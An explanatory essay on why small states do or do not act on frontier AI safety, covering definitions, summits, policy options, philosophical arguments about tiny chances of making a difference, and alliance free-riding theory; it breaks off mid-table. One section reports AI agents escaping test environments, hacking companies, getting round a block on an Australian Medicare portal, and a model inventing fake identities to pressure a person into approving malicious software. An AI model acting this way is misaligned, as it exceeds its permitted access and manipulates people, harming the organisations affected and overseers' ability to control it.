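# Why small states engage, or do not engage, with frontier AI safety policy

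## What is a small state, and what can it do about frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train these models, and almost all are in the United States or China. Frontier AI safety policy is government action meant to reduce the models' severe risks, such as loss of human control, misuse in making weapons, or large cyberattacks. Because those risks cross borders, a country without a frontier developer has a stake in how foreign companies build these models but little influence over those companies.

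Small states have the least influence over frontier AI, but some have acted anyway. Singapore runs an AI safety institute. Such institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). New Zealand did not join at the launch. People disagree about whether such efforts are worth a small government's time. The irrelevance argument is that a small state should not act because its contribution cannot change the outcome, while the leadership argument is that its action matters because it leads others to act.

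### Counting people or measuring dependence

The most common way to define a small state is by population. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, report that most academic definitions set the upper limit at 10 or 15 million people, though some go up to 30 million. Diplomats at the United Nations use the 10 million limit. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) describes the Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore helped to found in 1992, as a platform for states with fewer than 10 million people. The forum had 108 members in January 2020, and the ministry's *Small States*, an overview that runs to 2025, gives the same number. The limit is not strictly applied, since some members have stayed after their populations grew past it. The World Bank's Small States Forum is much smaller. An older description on Land Portal lists 48 members, all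 but five of them with fewer than 1.5 million people.

A numerical ceiling is easy to apply, but Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, objects that such numbers are arbitrary and adjust poorly for a country's wealth or the strength of its state. The main alternative is a relational definition. Wivel, in *Maximizing Influence by Leading the Council*, defines a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship, unable on its own to change how that relationship works. The political scientist Robert Keohane took a similar approach in 1969, when he asked whether a state could influence the international system at all. Long would go further and drop the category of small states. He points out that Mexico had 113 million people and the world's eleventh-largest economy, so nobody should call it small, yet it is plainly the weaker side in its dealings with the United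 States. A relationship can also be much more unequal militarily than in trade.

On frontier AI, the relational definition covers nearly every country. Even Germany, with more than 80 million people, cannot by itself alter the terms on which American companies train and release their models. The definition describes the predicament well but is useless for sorting countries. Here, a small state therefore means a sovereign state of roughly ten million people or fewer. Singapore has about six million, Finland and Norway about 5.6 million each, New Zealand a little over five million, Estonia 1.4 million and Iceland about 400,000. The limit is approximate to allow for cases like Sweden, which is just over it. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats Sweden as small. The wider term "small jurisdiction"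 also covers small self-governing units with legal powers of their own, such as the US state of Delaware.

A middle power is a state that has regional or diplomatic influence but is not a great power. Standard examples are Canada (about 41 million people), Australia (about 28 million) and South Korea (about 52 million). Writers on AI use the term more loosely. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) applies it to almost every country that is not a great power, including small ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI middle-power" more narrowly, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still has influence as a substantial market, a rule-maker that its neighbours copy, or a participant in international talks.

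Much of the research on AI policy outside the two leading countries is about middle powers, which have a substantial market but no frontier developer. Canada and Estonia both lack a frontier developer, so findings about Canada that follow from this should also apply to Estonia. But Estonia does not have a substantial market, so a finding that depends on a company's fear of losing Canadian customers provides little evidence about Estonia.

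### How concentrated frontier development is

Schwab and colleagues define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models. According to outside estimates of computing use, no company headquartered in France or Canada had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, including the well-known developers Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada.

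A looser measure gives a similar picture. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. RSIS notes that the United States and China also lead in private investment, research output and patent filings. Having a powerful supercomputer is not enough to close the gap. In July 2025 Finland and Switzerland each hosted one of the most powerful in the world, but neither had a frontier developer.

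### From Bletchley to the incidents of 2026

International talks devoted to frontier risks began in November 2023, when the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories included the United States, China, Singapore, Ireland and Switzerland, but not Finland, Norway or New Zealand.

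At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Singapore was the only small state among its ten founding members. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. By then the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

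The United Nations ran a slower parallel track, the only one in which every small state has a seat. The UN's *From AI to 'killer robots'* traces this track to an advisory body in 2023. Member states agreed a Global Digital Compact in 2024 and held a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies reported break-ins by their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, using software and often the internet. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from a test environment that should have been sealed off. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic searched its records of more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had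 hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar break-in on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

Agents also targeted government systems. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking up figures on medical spending got round a block on certain information in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The files it reached held aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, reported that agents had also made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts on a Canadian government archive in May and June, but it could not confidently tie these to OpenAI.

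How alarming this is depends on how one interprets it. Security specialists told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, that poor safeguards at the companies were to blame. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in his field would call Anthropic's error "sloppy". If he is right, the obvious remedy is to make a few companies take more care, which is where a small state has the least influence.

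The Associated Press timeline, which runs to 24 October 2026, lists no small state's government among the victims, but intrusions can go undetected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems missed the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched for them. A ministry in a country of two million people might well have had a similar intrusion without knowing.

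The incidents clearly helped prompt governments to speak, but the evidence that they were the cause is mixed. The signatories of the September 2026 call wrote that capable AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real systems, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* names reports of worrying AI capabilities as the trigger. But Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people at the AI companies themselves, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Australia announced the Medicare breach only after the launch, so it cannot have been the public prompt.

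### Five things a government can do

A government can impose duties on developers, such as having a model tested before release. To do this, it needs a law that reaches foreign companies, officials able to judge compliance, and a penalty that would make a company comply rather than leave the country. Few governments have all three. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions in twenty jurisdictions and found that, as of 30 July 2026, only 22 percent were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Most binding provisions apply to those who buy or deploy AI. The sample covers middle powers, but small states face a greater difficulty because they have the same lack of jurisdiction and fewer customers to give them bargaining power. Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland are better placed than their size suggests because they belong to the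 European Union, whose AI Act regulates developers on their behalf.

Testing models requires less legal authority but more expertise. Testers must be specialists, whom frontier developers also want to hire. They need computing power and access to the models, ideally before release and with safeguards switched off, but in most countries a developer can refuse that access. They also need a secure place to work, because a testing body that cannot contain what it tests adds to the risk. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-equipped public testers, published an account of nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In a test the institute ran that summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press a person into approving malicious software, the Associated Press reports. Schwab and colleagues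 note that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

Collecting incident reports takes fewer resources. It requires an office that developers know to contact, a legal duty to report within a deadline, and a few people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. Without these, reports can arrive late, as happened in Australia. OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion in August but told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, in an email to a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages suggest delays within the government as well. Most countries in Schwab and colleagues' sample rely on reporting rules from older regimes, which bind the firm that uses a model but not the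 company that built it. A state does not need a large population to collect reports, but a legal deadline works only if developers are willing to meet it.

Resilience measures limit the harm AI does inside a country, whatever happens to the models themselves. They require money, competent administrators and ordinary domestic law, but not the agreement of any developer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes two steps that a small state can take. After the breach, Australia's minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved from an ageing system to a better protected one, and a taskforce began to review how the government handles such incidents.

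Even so, resilience also depends on others. Daniel Remler, a former US State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) to analyse and patch its breach because it could not rely on an American one. Defenders in a country with no models of its own will always have to choose between foreign ones.

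The last option is to negotiate with other countries over common standards, shared testing or a treaty. The main constraint is a shortage of people who know both diplomacy and the technology. Thorhallsson and Steinsson observe that small states cannot field large diplomatic services and struggle to build specialised knowledge across many subjects. Successful small states pick a few issues and form coalitions. In 2023, for instance, 55 members of the Forum of Small States formed a group to promote middle-ground positions in the United Nations talks on the Pact for the Future.

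Access to information can also be a problem in diplomacy. Early in the Cold War, the United States refused to share intelligence with Iceland, saying Iceland could not store it safely. A small state that wants to see confidential test results from a frontier developer, or from a larger country's institute, should expect to be asked whether it can keep them secure.

### Who pays and who benefits

Economists would sort these five actions by who gains from them. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that isn't used up when someone enjoys it. A lighthouse is the textbook example because it guides every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. A safer frontier model is close to a public good. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, people in Reykjavik gain as much as people in the country that paid for the test, without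 reducing anyone else's benefit. Free riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

Model tests, treaties, duties on developers and incident reports shared between governments all produce benefits of this sort. Resilience mostly does not, because a better protected Australian server protects Australians. The difference is large for a small state. Norway has fewer than one in a thousand of the world's people, so if the benefits of a safer model are spread roughly evenly per person, more than 99.9 percent of the benefit of a Norwegian testing programme goes to people outside Norway, while Norwegian taxpayers pay the full cost. Money spent on Norway's own hospitals and power grid benefits almost only people in Norway.

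## Can one small country's action make any difference?

Free riding is one reason for a small state to leave frontier AI safety to others. The irrelevance argument gives a different one. A free rider thinks that its contribution would help but would rather not make it. A government persuaded by the irrelevance argument thinks that its contribution would achieve nothing. The argument runs like this:

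1. A government should spend money on reducing a risk only if the spending could reduce it.
2. The risk from frontier models depends on what a few companies, and the governments of the United States and China, decide.
3. Nothing a small state does will change those decisions.
4. So a small state should not spend money on reducing the risk from frontier models.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Almost nobody thinks governments should pay for things that cannot work, and the claim that a few companies and two governments make most of the decisions is close to true. The premise most open to dispute is that nothing a small state does will change those decisions. People who say this may mean that the state's effect would be too small to matter, or that the state is too unlikely to have any effect. A good reply to one of these claims may not answer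 the other. The argument also does not apply to resilience measures, which help whatever the companies decide.

### The climate version

The argument that one small country's action makes little difference is most familiar from climate policy. New Zealand produces 0.17 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the *FAQs* of the Climate Change Commission, which advises the country's government. The commission wrote this before February 2025, but the share has probably changed little. Indian Weekender's *New Zealand's annual greenhouse gas emissions drop slightly, latest data shows* reports that the country's emissions, before subtracting what forests absorb, fell by only 0.1 percent between 2023 and 2024. If New Zealand stopped emitting altogether, the argument goes, the climate would hardly change, while New Zealanders would bear the whole cost.

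The usual reply is to add up the small emitters. The commission points out that countries that each produce less than 1 percent of the total together account for about a third of it. That figure makes the reply look a little stronger than it is, because it includes countries that emit several times as much as New Zealand. Climate Change Tracker, a website on emissions, counts 157 countries with less than 0.5 percent each. Together they produce 15 percent, which is still about a third as much as China, the United States and India combined.

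The total alone does not show that any one country should act. New Zealand controls only its own 0.17 percent, and the other 156 countries will make their own choices. The reply works because each tonne of gas adds a little warming whatever anyone else emits, so if the total does great harm, each country's share must do some of it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended this kind of reasoning against the view that an effect nobody can notice cannot matter. He imagined a thousand wounded men lying in a desert, desperately thirsty, and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. Each person can pour their pint into a cart, and the men will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice once he has had a reasonable drink. If unnoticeable benefits counted for nothing, then once a hundred people had poured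 in their pints, the other nine hundred would have no reason to add theirs, which Parfit thought was plainly wrong.

Parfit offered two explanations of why the men should pour. Either tiny benefits are real and add up across a thousand men, or each person should act because the group together does a great deal of good. In 1984 he preferred the appeal to the group because it was less controversial. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he changed his mind and concluded that the effects of single acts are enough to explain why each person should act. If the appeal to the group were sound, a small state such as New Zealand could justify its emissions cuts by what small emitters achieve together. On Parfit's later view, it has to point to something that its own cuts achieve, which it can do with greenhouse gases.

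### The Dutch court's answer

Dutch courts have ruled on the excuse that one country's action makes no difference. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the state for cutting greenhouse gas emissions too slowly. The state argued, among other things, that Dutch emissions were minimal beside the world's and that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. It lost in 2015, in 2018, and finally on 20 December 2019, when the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and ranked 34th of 208 countries by emissions, so it is not a small state in the sense used here, but smaller countries use the same excuse.

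The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected the excuse that one country's share of emissions is too small to matter, partly on legal grounds. Under the United Nations climate convention, every country is expected to do what is necessary, and international law forbids countries to harm one another, so each country is responsible for its own part of the damage. The court also reasoned that accepting the excuse would let any country escape its duty by pointing to its small share or to other countries' failures, whereas rejecting it gives the best chance that all of them contribute. Finally, the court held that "no reduction is negligible", because the world can emit only so much more before it passes the temperature limits that governments have agreed, and every cut leaves more room in that budget.

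International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* notes that the case put pressure on the Dutch government to move faster and do more, although the Climate Act and Climate Agreement of 2019 were already in preparation.

### Why adding up shares fails for AI

The reply from shares does not apply to frontier AI, because small states train almost no frontier models. If all 108 members of the Forum of Small States banned the training of such models, developers would still train about as many. Small states supply some engineers, electricity and customers, but a developer can probably replace what any one state provides.

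For the same reason, most of the Dutch judgment does not apply to frontier AI. The court told the Netherlands to do its part in cutting emissions. It could measure that part because scientists had calculated that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, and governments had repeatedly endorsed that range at conferences. A country that trains no frontier models has no comparable part to do.

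Part of the Dutch court's legal reasoning might apply to AI. As the court reads Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that knows of a real and immediate risk to its residents' lives must take suitable measures against it. A Norwegian or a Finn could try to build a case about AI on this duty, but it would not help people in New Zealand or Singapore, which are outside the convention. A suitable measure is one that would help to avert the danger, so a court hearing a Norwegian case would still have to decide whether anything Norway did would help, which is the question the irrelevance argument raises. Anyone suing over frontier AI would also lack a scientific consensus accepted by both sides, which the Dutch court could rely on.

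So the case for acting has to rest on a small state's influence over what others do. Climate campaigners use this argument too. Gen Less' *New Zealand isn't too small to make a difference*, on a government website, suggests that New Zealand can inspire other small countries. Vanuatu, which emits almost nothing, led the campaign that brought states' climate duties before the International Court of Justice. In climate policy, though, influence adds to the direct effect of emitting less, while a small state's action on frontier AI has hardly any direct effect.

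### Small chances

The change from shares to influence also changes the philosophical problem. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes a survey in which the philosopher Julia Nefsky separated cases where one person has a tiny chance of making a difference from cases where the difference would be tiny. Cutting New Zealand's emissions is certain to make a tiny difference, while lobbying for an AI treaty will almost certainly make no difference but has some chance of making a very large one.

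Parfit thought small chances were easier to defend than small effects, because one can plausibly deny that a benefit nobody notices is a benefit, but a small chance is still a chance. In his main example, a voter in a large and closely fought American state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit Americans on average. The expected benefit of voting is the average benefit per American, multiplied by the number of Americans and divided by 100 million. With about 200 million Americans at the time, this is twice the average benefit. For somebody who cares about everyone equally, voting is therefore worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting.

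Parfit also considered engineers who design nuclear reactors. A reactor might have many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If the engineers ignored every risk that small, there would soon be a catastrophe. He concluded that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it could affect a great many people or when they will take it many times.

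Unlike a vote, which can decide an election, one country's effort cannot secure a treaty unless others join. Parfit later examined cases where one person's effort achieves nothing without enough others. If trying has no downside and there is the slightest chance that enough others will try, then trying is right, since it can only help. If trying has a downside, an effort that too few others join makes things slightly worse, so each person has to predict what the rest will do. Signing a joint appeal has almost no downside, though it could annoy a larger ally. Spending $10 million a year on specialists is a real cost, so a finance minister may fairly ask who else is likely to join.

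### Budolfson's objection

When nobody can say whose action will tip the balance, one approach is to assume that everyone has an equal chance of doing so. The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan argued along these lines about eating meat. Budolfson (2018) quotes Norcross's version in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Suppose that each American who eats chicken eats 25 a year, and that the industry does not respond to individual customers but breeds 250,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who stop. One person who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. That is an expected 25 birds a year, the number the person used to eat.

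Budolfson thinks it is a mistake to assume an equal chance, and gives the example of a T-shirt seller. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest cheaply. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. His sales record shows that this month's sales will almost certainly not come to exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of one purchase is close to zero. It would be one extra shirt if each buyer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more. Budolfson calls the gap between normal sales and the trigger a buffer, and he argues that real supply chains are full of them. The distance from the tipping point matters most, and people often know something about it.

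Diplomacy also has buffers that can absorb a change in support. If the United States has firmly decided against a treaty, the number of small states in favour could rise from 20 to 40 with no effect on the outcome. Being one of the United Nations' 193 members therefore does not necessarily give a state a 1 in 193 chance of deciding whether a treaty happens.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that buffers prove less than Budolfson wants. If they are so wide that one person has no reason to act, they are equally a reason for the whole group not to act, so the individual's reasons don't conflict with the group's. This is right when the group is too small to get through the buffer, but it doesn't fit Richard's shop. There, 4,001 extra buyers would be certain to push him over 18,000 even in his worst month and get 5,000 more shirts printed, although any one of them acting alone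 would have had almost no effect. A small state's chance of making a difference alone therefore needs to be estimated separately from a coalition's. Twenty governments might have a fair chance where one has practically none, but if twenty also have practically none, combining their efforts will not help.

The same reasoning can also work in a small state's favour. Budolfson's objection rules out using the average in place of evidence, but the real chance could still be higher than the average. A producer cannot tell one shopper from millions of others, whereas governments are few and can see what the others do. A government that hosts the talks or drafts the text while the large states are undecided could have a much better chance of making a difference than 1 in 193.

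### An illustrative break-even sum

How large would the chance have to be? A simple sum, similar in form to Parfit's sum for voting, gives an idea. Every number in it is an assumption chosen for illustration. Consider a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including everyone in a small state. Action by that state pays if

Δp × N × v > C

where Δp is the amount by which the action cuts the probability of the catastrophe, N is the state's population, v is the value that its government places on one life, and C is what the action costs. Governments use values like v when they decide, for instance, whether a safer road is worth building.

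Suppose a country of 5 million people values a life at $5 million and is considering a $10 million programme. Its residents' lives are worth 5 million × $5 million, or $25 trillion, so the break-even Δp is $10 million ÷ $25 trillion, or 4 in 10 million. The programme costs $2 per resident, so the country must decide whether reducing a person's risk of death by 4 in 10 million is worth $2.

Now suppose the programme works only by helping to bring about a treaty, and that the treaty would cut the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point, say from 5 percent to 4 percent. The programme breaks even if it has a 1 in 25,000 chance of deciding whether the treaty happens (4 in 10 million divided by 1 in 100).

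The calculation counts only the country's own residents, so the programme can be worth its cost even if nearly all of the benefit goes to foreigners. A government that counted all 8 billion people equally would need a chance of only 1 in 40 million. Governments mostly answer to their own voters, so the stricter test of counting only residents is more useful.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, a life is worth $5 million.

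| Population | Cost | Cut in risk from the treaty | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $10 million | 1 percentage point | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1.4 million (Estonia) | $10 million | 1 percentage point | 1 in 7,000 |
| 400,000 (Iceland) | $10 million | 1 percentage point | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 million | $100 million | 1 percentage point | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 million | $10 million | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 2,500 |
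| 5 million | $100 million | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 250 |

The smallest countries need the highest chance of making a difference to justify the same spending, because they have fewer lives to save. Iceland would need a chance of only 1 in 25,000 if it spent $800,000 instead of $10 million. The required chance is also higher for a less deadly catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill one person in a hundred, the country of 5 million would need a chance of 1 in 250.

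### How far to trust the result

The main danger in this calculation is that a chance of 1 in 25,000 sounds easy to reach. A country needs at least that chance for the programme to be worth its cost, but nobody knows what its chance actually is. One could try to estimate it in steps. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the large states will seriously consider a treaty and, if they do, a 1 percent chance that the outcome will be close enough for one small state to matter. If this state then has a 10 percent chance of tipping the outcome, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000 and the programme is worth its cost. If the last figure is 1 percent, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000 and the programme is not worth its cost. Few people could say confidently whether 10 percent or 1 percent is closer to the truth.

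Some philosophers think that this ignorance need not prevent a decision. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an essay on utilitarianism, distinguishes consequences that people can foresee from those that nobody could know. Saving a life has a foreseeable benefit, so it has positive expected value even though its distant effects are unknown. This answer works less well for a treaty campaign, because its intended benefit is uncertain as well as its distant side effects.

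The chance also changes as other countries act. In one version of Parfit's story about the wounded men, the cart holds only a thousand pints and is already full, so anyone who arrives with another pint has no reason to pour it in, because it would overflow. A small state that joins a campaign late may add little if the campaign already has all the small supporters it can use, but it may add a lot if the campaign is one supporter short of being taken seriously. So knowing the value of starting the September 2026 call gives a government little idea of the value of joining it a month later.

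An effort can also backfire. A new forum might draw attention from a better one, or a weak treaty might satisfy governments that would otherwise have held out for a strong one. Suppose a programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and a 1 in 50,000 chance of raising it by the same amount. The net chance is about 1 in 33,000, and a programme that seemed worth its cost no longer is. The Dutch state made a similar point in the Urgenda case when it warned that cuts at home would let other European countries emit more and might drive companies abroad. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, the appeal court answered that other countries would not necessarily emit more and that the state had not shown that companies would leave. A government weighing costs and benefits has to allow for such effects even when nobody has proved them, though a court can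 require proof from whoever raises them.

Finally, the money has other uses. At break-even, the $10 million programme saves two of the country's own residents in expectation, because 4 in 10 million multiplied by 5 million is two. If safer roads would save a life for every $1 million spent, spending the $10 million on roads would save ten. The programme would then need a chance of 1 in 5,000 to do as well. The money could also go to resilience measures, which protect residents whether or not there is a treaty.

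Qualified staff may be a tighter limit than money. Two dollars per resident is a small item in a rich country's budget, but if its few qualified officials spend a year on treaty talks, they cannot spend that year protecting hospitals and power grids at home.

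## Why do small states leave the work to larger ones?

Even a government that rejects the irrelevance argument may choose to free ride. Economists have studied that choice most closely in military alliances.

In the early 1960s many Americans complained that their NATO allies were not paying enough. The smaller members spent a lower share of their income on defence than the United States did, although the European ones were much closer to the Soviet Union. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that each country was following its own interests, though some observers blamed a lack of responsibility.

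### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Their model has two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. An army that deters an attack on one also deters an attack on the other, so each benefits from whatever the other spends. Each country buys defence until another unit would cost it more than that unit is worth to it. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it buys more before reaching that point. The amount it buys is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought on its own, so Little Atlantis buys none.

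In practice, a small ally usually buys some defence of its own. Its partner's army saves it money, which works like a rise in income, and richer countries want more of most things, including defence. This makes the imbalance smaller, but Little Atlantis still pays less than its share.

Suppose one unit of AI safety, such as a year of thorough model testing, is worth 10 to a large state and 1 to a small one. If the unit costs 5, the large state gains 5 by buying it alone. The small state then gets a benefit of 1 for free, whereas it would have lost 4 by buying the unit itself.

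If the unit costs 10.5, neither state buys it alone, because the large state values it at 10 and the small state at 1. Both would gain if they bought it together and the small state paid between 0.5 and 1. A single small state can strike that bargain with the large one, but if there are ten small states, any of them could supply the missing 0.5, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

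So the theory predicts that large members will pay a disproportionate share and that the group as a whole will spend too little. Olson and Zeckhauser drew no moral conclusion from this. They thought American appeals to fairness would cause quarrels without raising anyone's spending, because low spending served the small allies' interests. Zeckhauser later pointed to a similar pattern in OPEC, the oil producers' group, where Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep cuts in output to keep the price up for everyone.

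A "large" member in this theory is one that places a high total value on the good. Members with more people and money usually do, but a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a richer one further away. A small state that worried about frontier AI much more than its neighbours did would contribute more than its size suggests.

### What NATO spending shows

The first evidence fitted the theory. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Norway 3.9 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal, the main exception, had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, though some of its forces were fighting an independence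 movement in Angola, which did little for the other allies.

The pattern did not last. According to Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, a study by Sandler and Forbes found that the correlation had fallen to 0.10 by 1975. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign that rich allies bore poor allies' share of the burden between 1999 and 2009, though they found some in 2010. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* reports that the political scientist Josh Alley, who studied 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, found little evidence of free riding by members with small economies. One possible reason, according to Statecraft Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Virginia, is that alliance security is less of a public good than the theory assumes.

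Plümper and Neumayer object to the original test because the United States had troops and interests all over the world, so it would have spent more than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. They looked instead at how each ally's spending grew between 1956 and 1988 in response to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when that was faster. An ally that fully matched either one did not count as a free rider. By this measure, all but one of the smaller allies were free riders, but the smallest did no more free riding than the middle-sized ones. Excluding Portugal, the allies close to the Soviet bloc did less free riding than those further away. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that an ally that started with very low spending and then kept pace would look like a full contributor under their method.

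Some of NATO's smallest members now spend the most on defence for their size. NATO estimates that in 2026 Lithuania will spend 5.33 percent of GDP, Estonia 5.11 and Latvia 4.92, compared with 3 to 3.5 percent for the United States, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) from ICDS, an Estonian research centre. Norway spent €2,768 per person in 2025 and the United States €2,177, according to ERR News' *Estonia spends €769 per person on national defense in 2025*.

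The obvious explanation for small allies' defence spending is that they fear Russia and doubt that the United States will keep paying. Pedersen and Ohrt found that the size of an ally's economy did not determine the share of GDP it spent on defence between 2009 and 2019. Small allies still free rode somewhat, but less than expected, because they benefited directly from their own spending. An Estonian brigade, for example, helps the whole alliance but mainly defends Estonia.

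NATO is an imperfect guide to how small states will act on AI safety. Unlike a brigade, a safer model protects foreigners as much as the people who paid for the work. Frontier AI also has no front line that would make one small country feel more exposed than another. Both differences suggest that small states will free ride more on AI safety than the Baltic states do on defence.

### Sum, best effort and weakest link

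The example with Big Atlantis assumes that efforts add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that they often do not. Some public goods depend on the total effort, others only on the largest single effort, and others only on the smallest. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global problems the same way. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, deflecting an asteroid on the largest single effort, and eradicating smallpox on the country that does least.

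Suppose three states make efforts of 8, 3 and 1. The sum is 12, the best effort is 8 and the weakest link is 1. If the smallest state raises its effort to 2, the sum rises by a twelfth, the best effort stays at 8 and the weakest link doubles. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-effort goods, and its experiments strongly confirmed this.

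Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is closest to a best-effort good. If one laboratory finds a reliable method and publishes it, every developer can use it, and a weaker method found elsewhere adds little. A small state therefore wastes money if it only repeats a larger laboratory's work. But nobody knows in advance who will succeed. If ten teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent, and an eleventh team raises it to 43 percent. So a small state has some reason to fund research if its team tries something the others are not trying.

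A country with loose rules can become a lax haven, where developers train or release models that stricter countries forbid. Preventing this is a weakest-link problem, because one haven undoes much of what the other countries have achieved if developers can move there. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager warn in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that national standards work less well when countries are in a race to the bottom. A small state can matter a great deal here, because Iceland's refusal to become the haven is worth as much as Germany's if both could host the same developer.

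This is harder than an ordinary weakest-link good in one respect, because a lax haven gains investment, jobs and tax revenue, while a country that neglects smallpox gains little. A small state with cheap electricity might gain more from being a haven than its own residents would lose from the added risk. It may also see no point in refusing to become one if it expects another country to accept. An agreement in which each country refuses as long as the others do would remove that second reason, and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on goods of roughly this kind. Large states can also act directly. AI development depends on a supply chain with several chokepoints, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, so the countries that control advanced chips could stop supplying a haven. To the extent that this works, the small state's own rules matter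 less.

An incident report usually gives testers and developers one more case to learn from, and a country that sees one in a hundred incidents can supply about one in a hundred reports. That contribution is small, but it costs little, and the reporting office also helps its own country by telling ministers what has happened to their systems. Occasionally a single report is far more valuable. If the same agent is breaking into systems in several countries, a small state could be the first to notice and warn the others.

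### Other reasons for doing little

Free riding is one of several possible explanations for why a small state does nothing about frontier AI, and each leads to different predictions. The state may instead lack the staff or the money, it may be afraid of annoying a larger ally, or its ministers may never have thought about the subject.

| Explanation | What would make the state do more | Evidence to look for |
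|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Larger states do less, or keep the benefits for contributors | Officials cite other countries' work as a reason to hold back |
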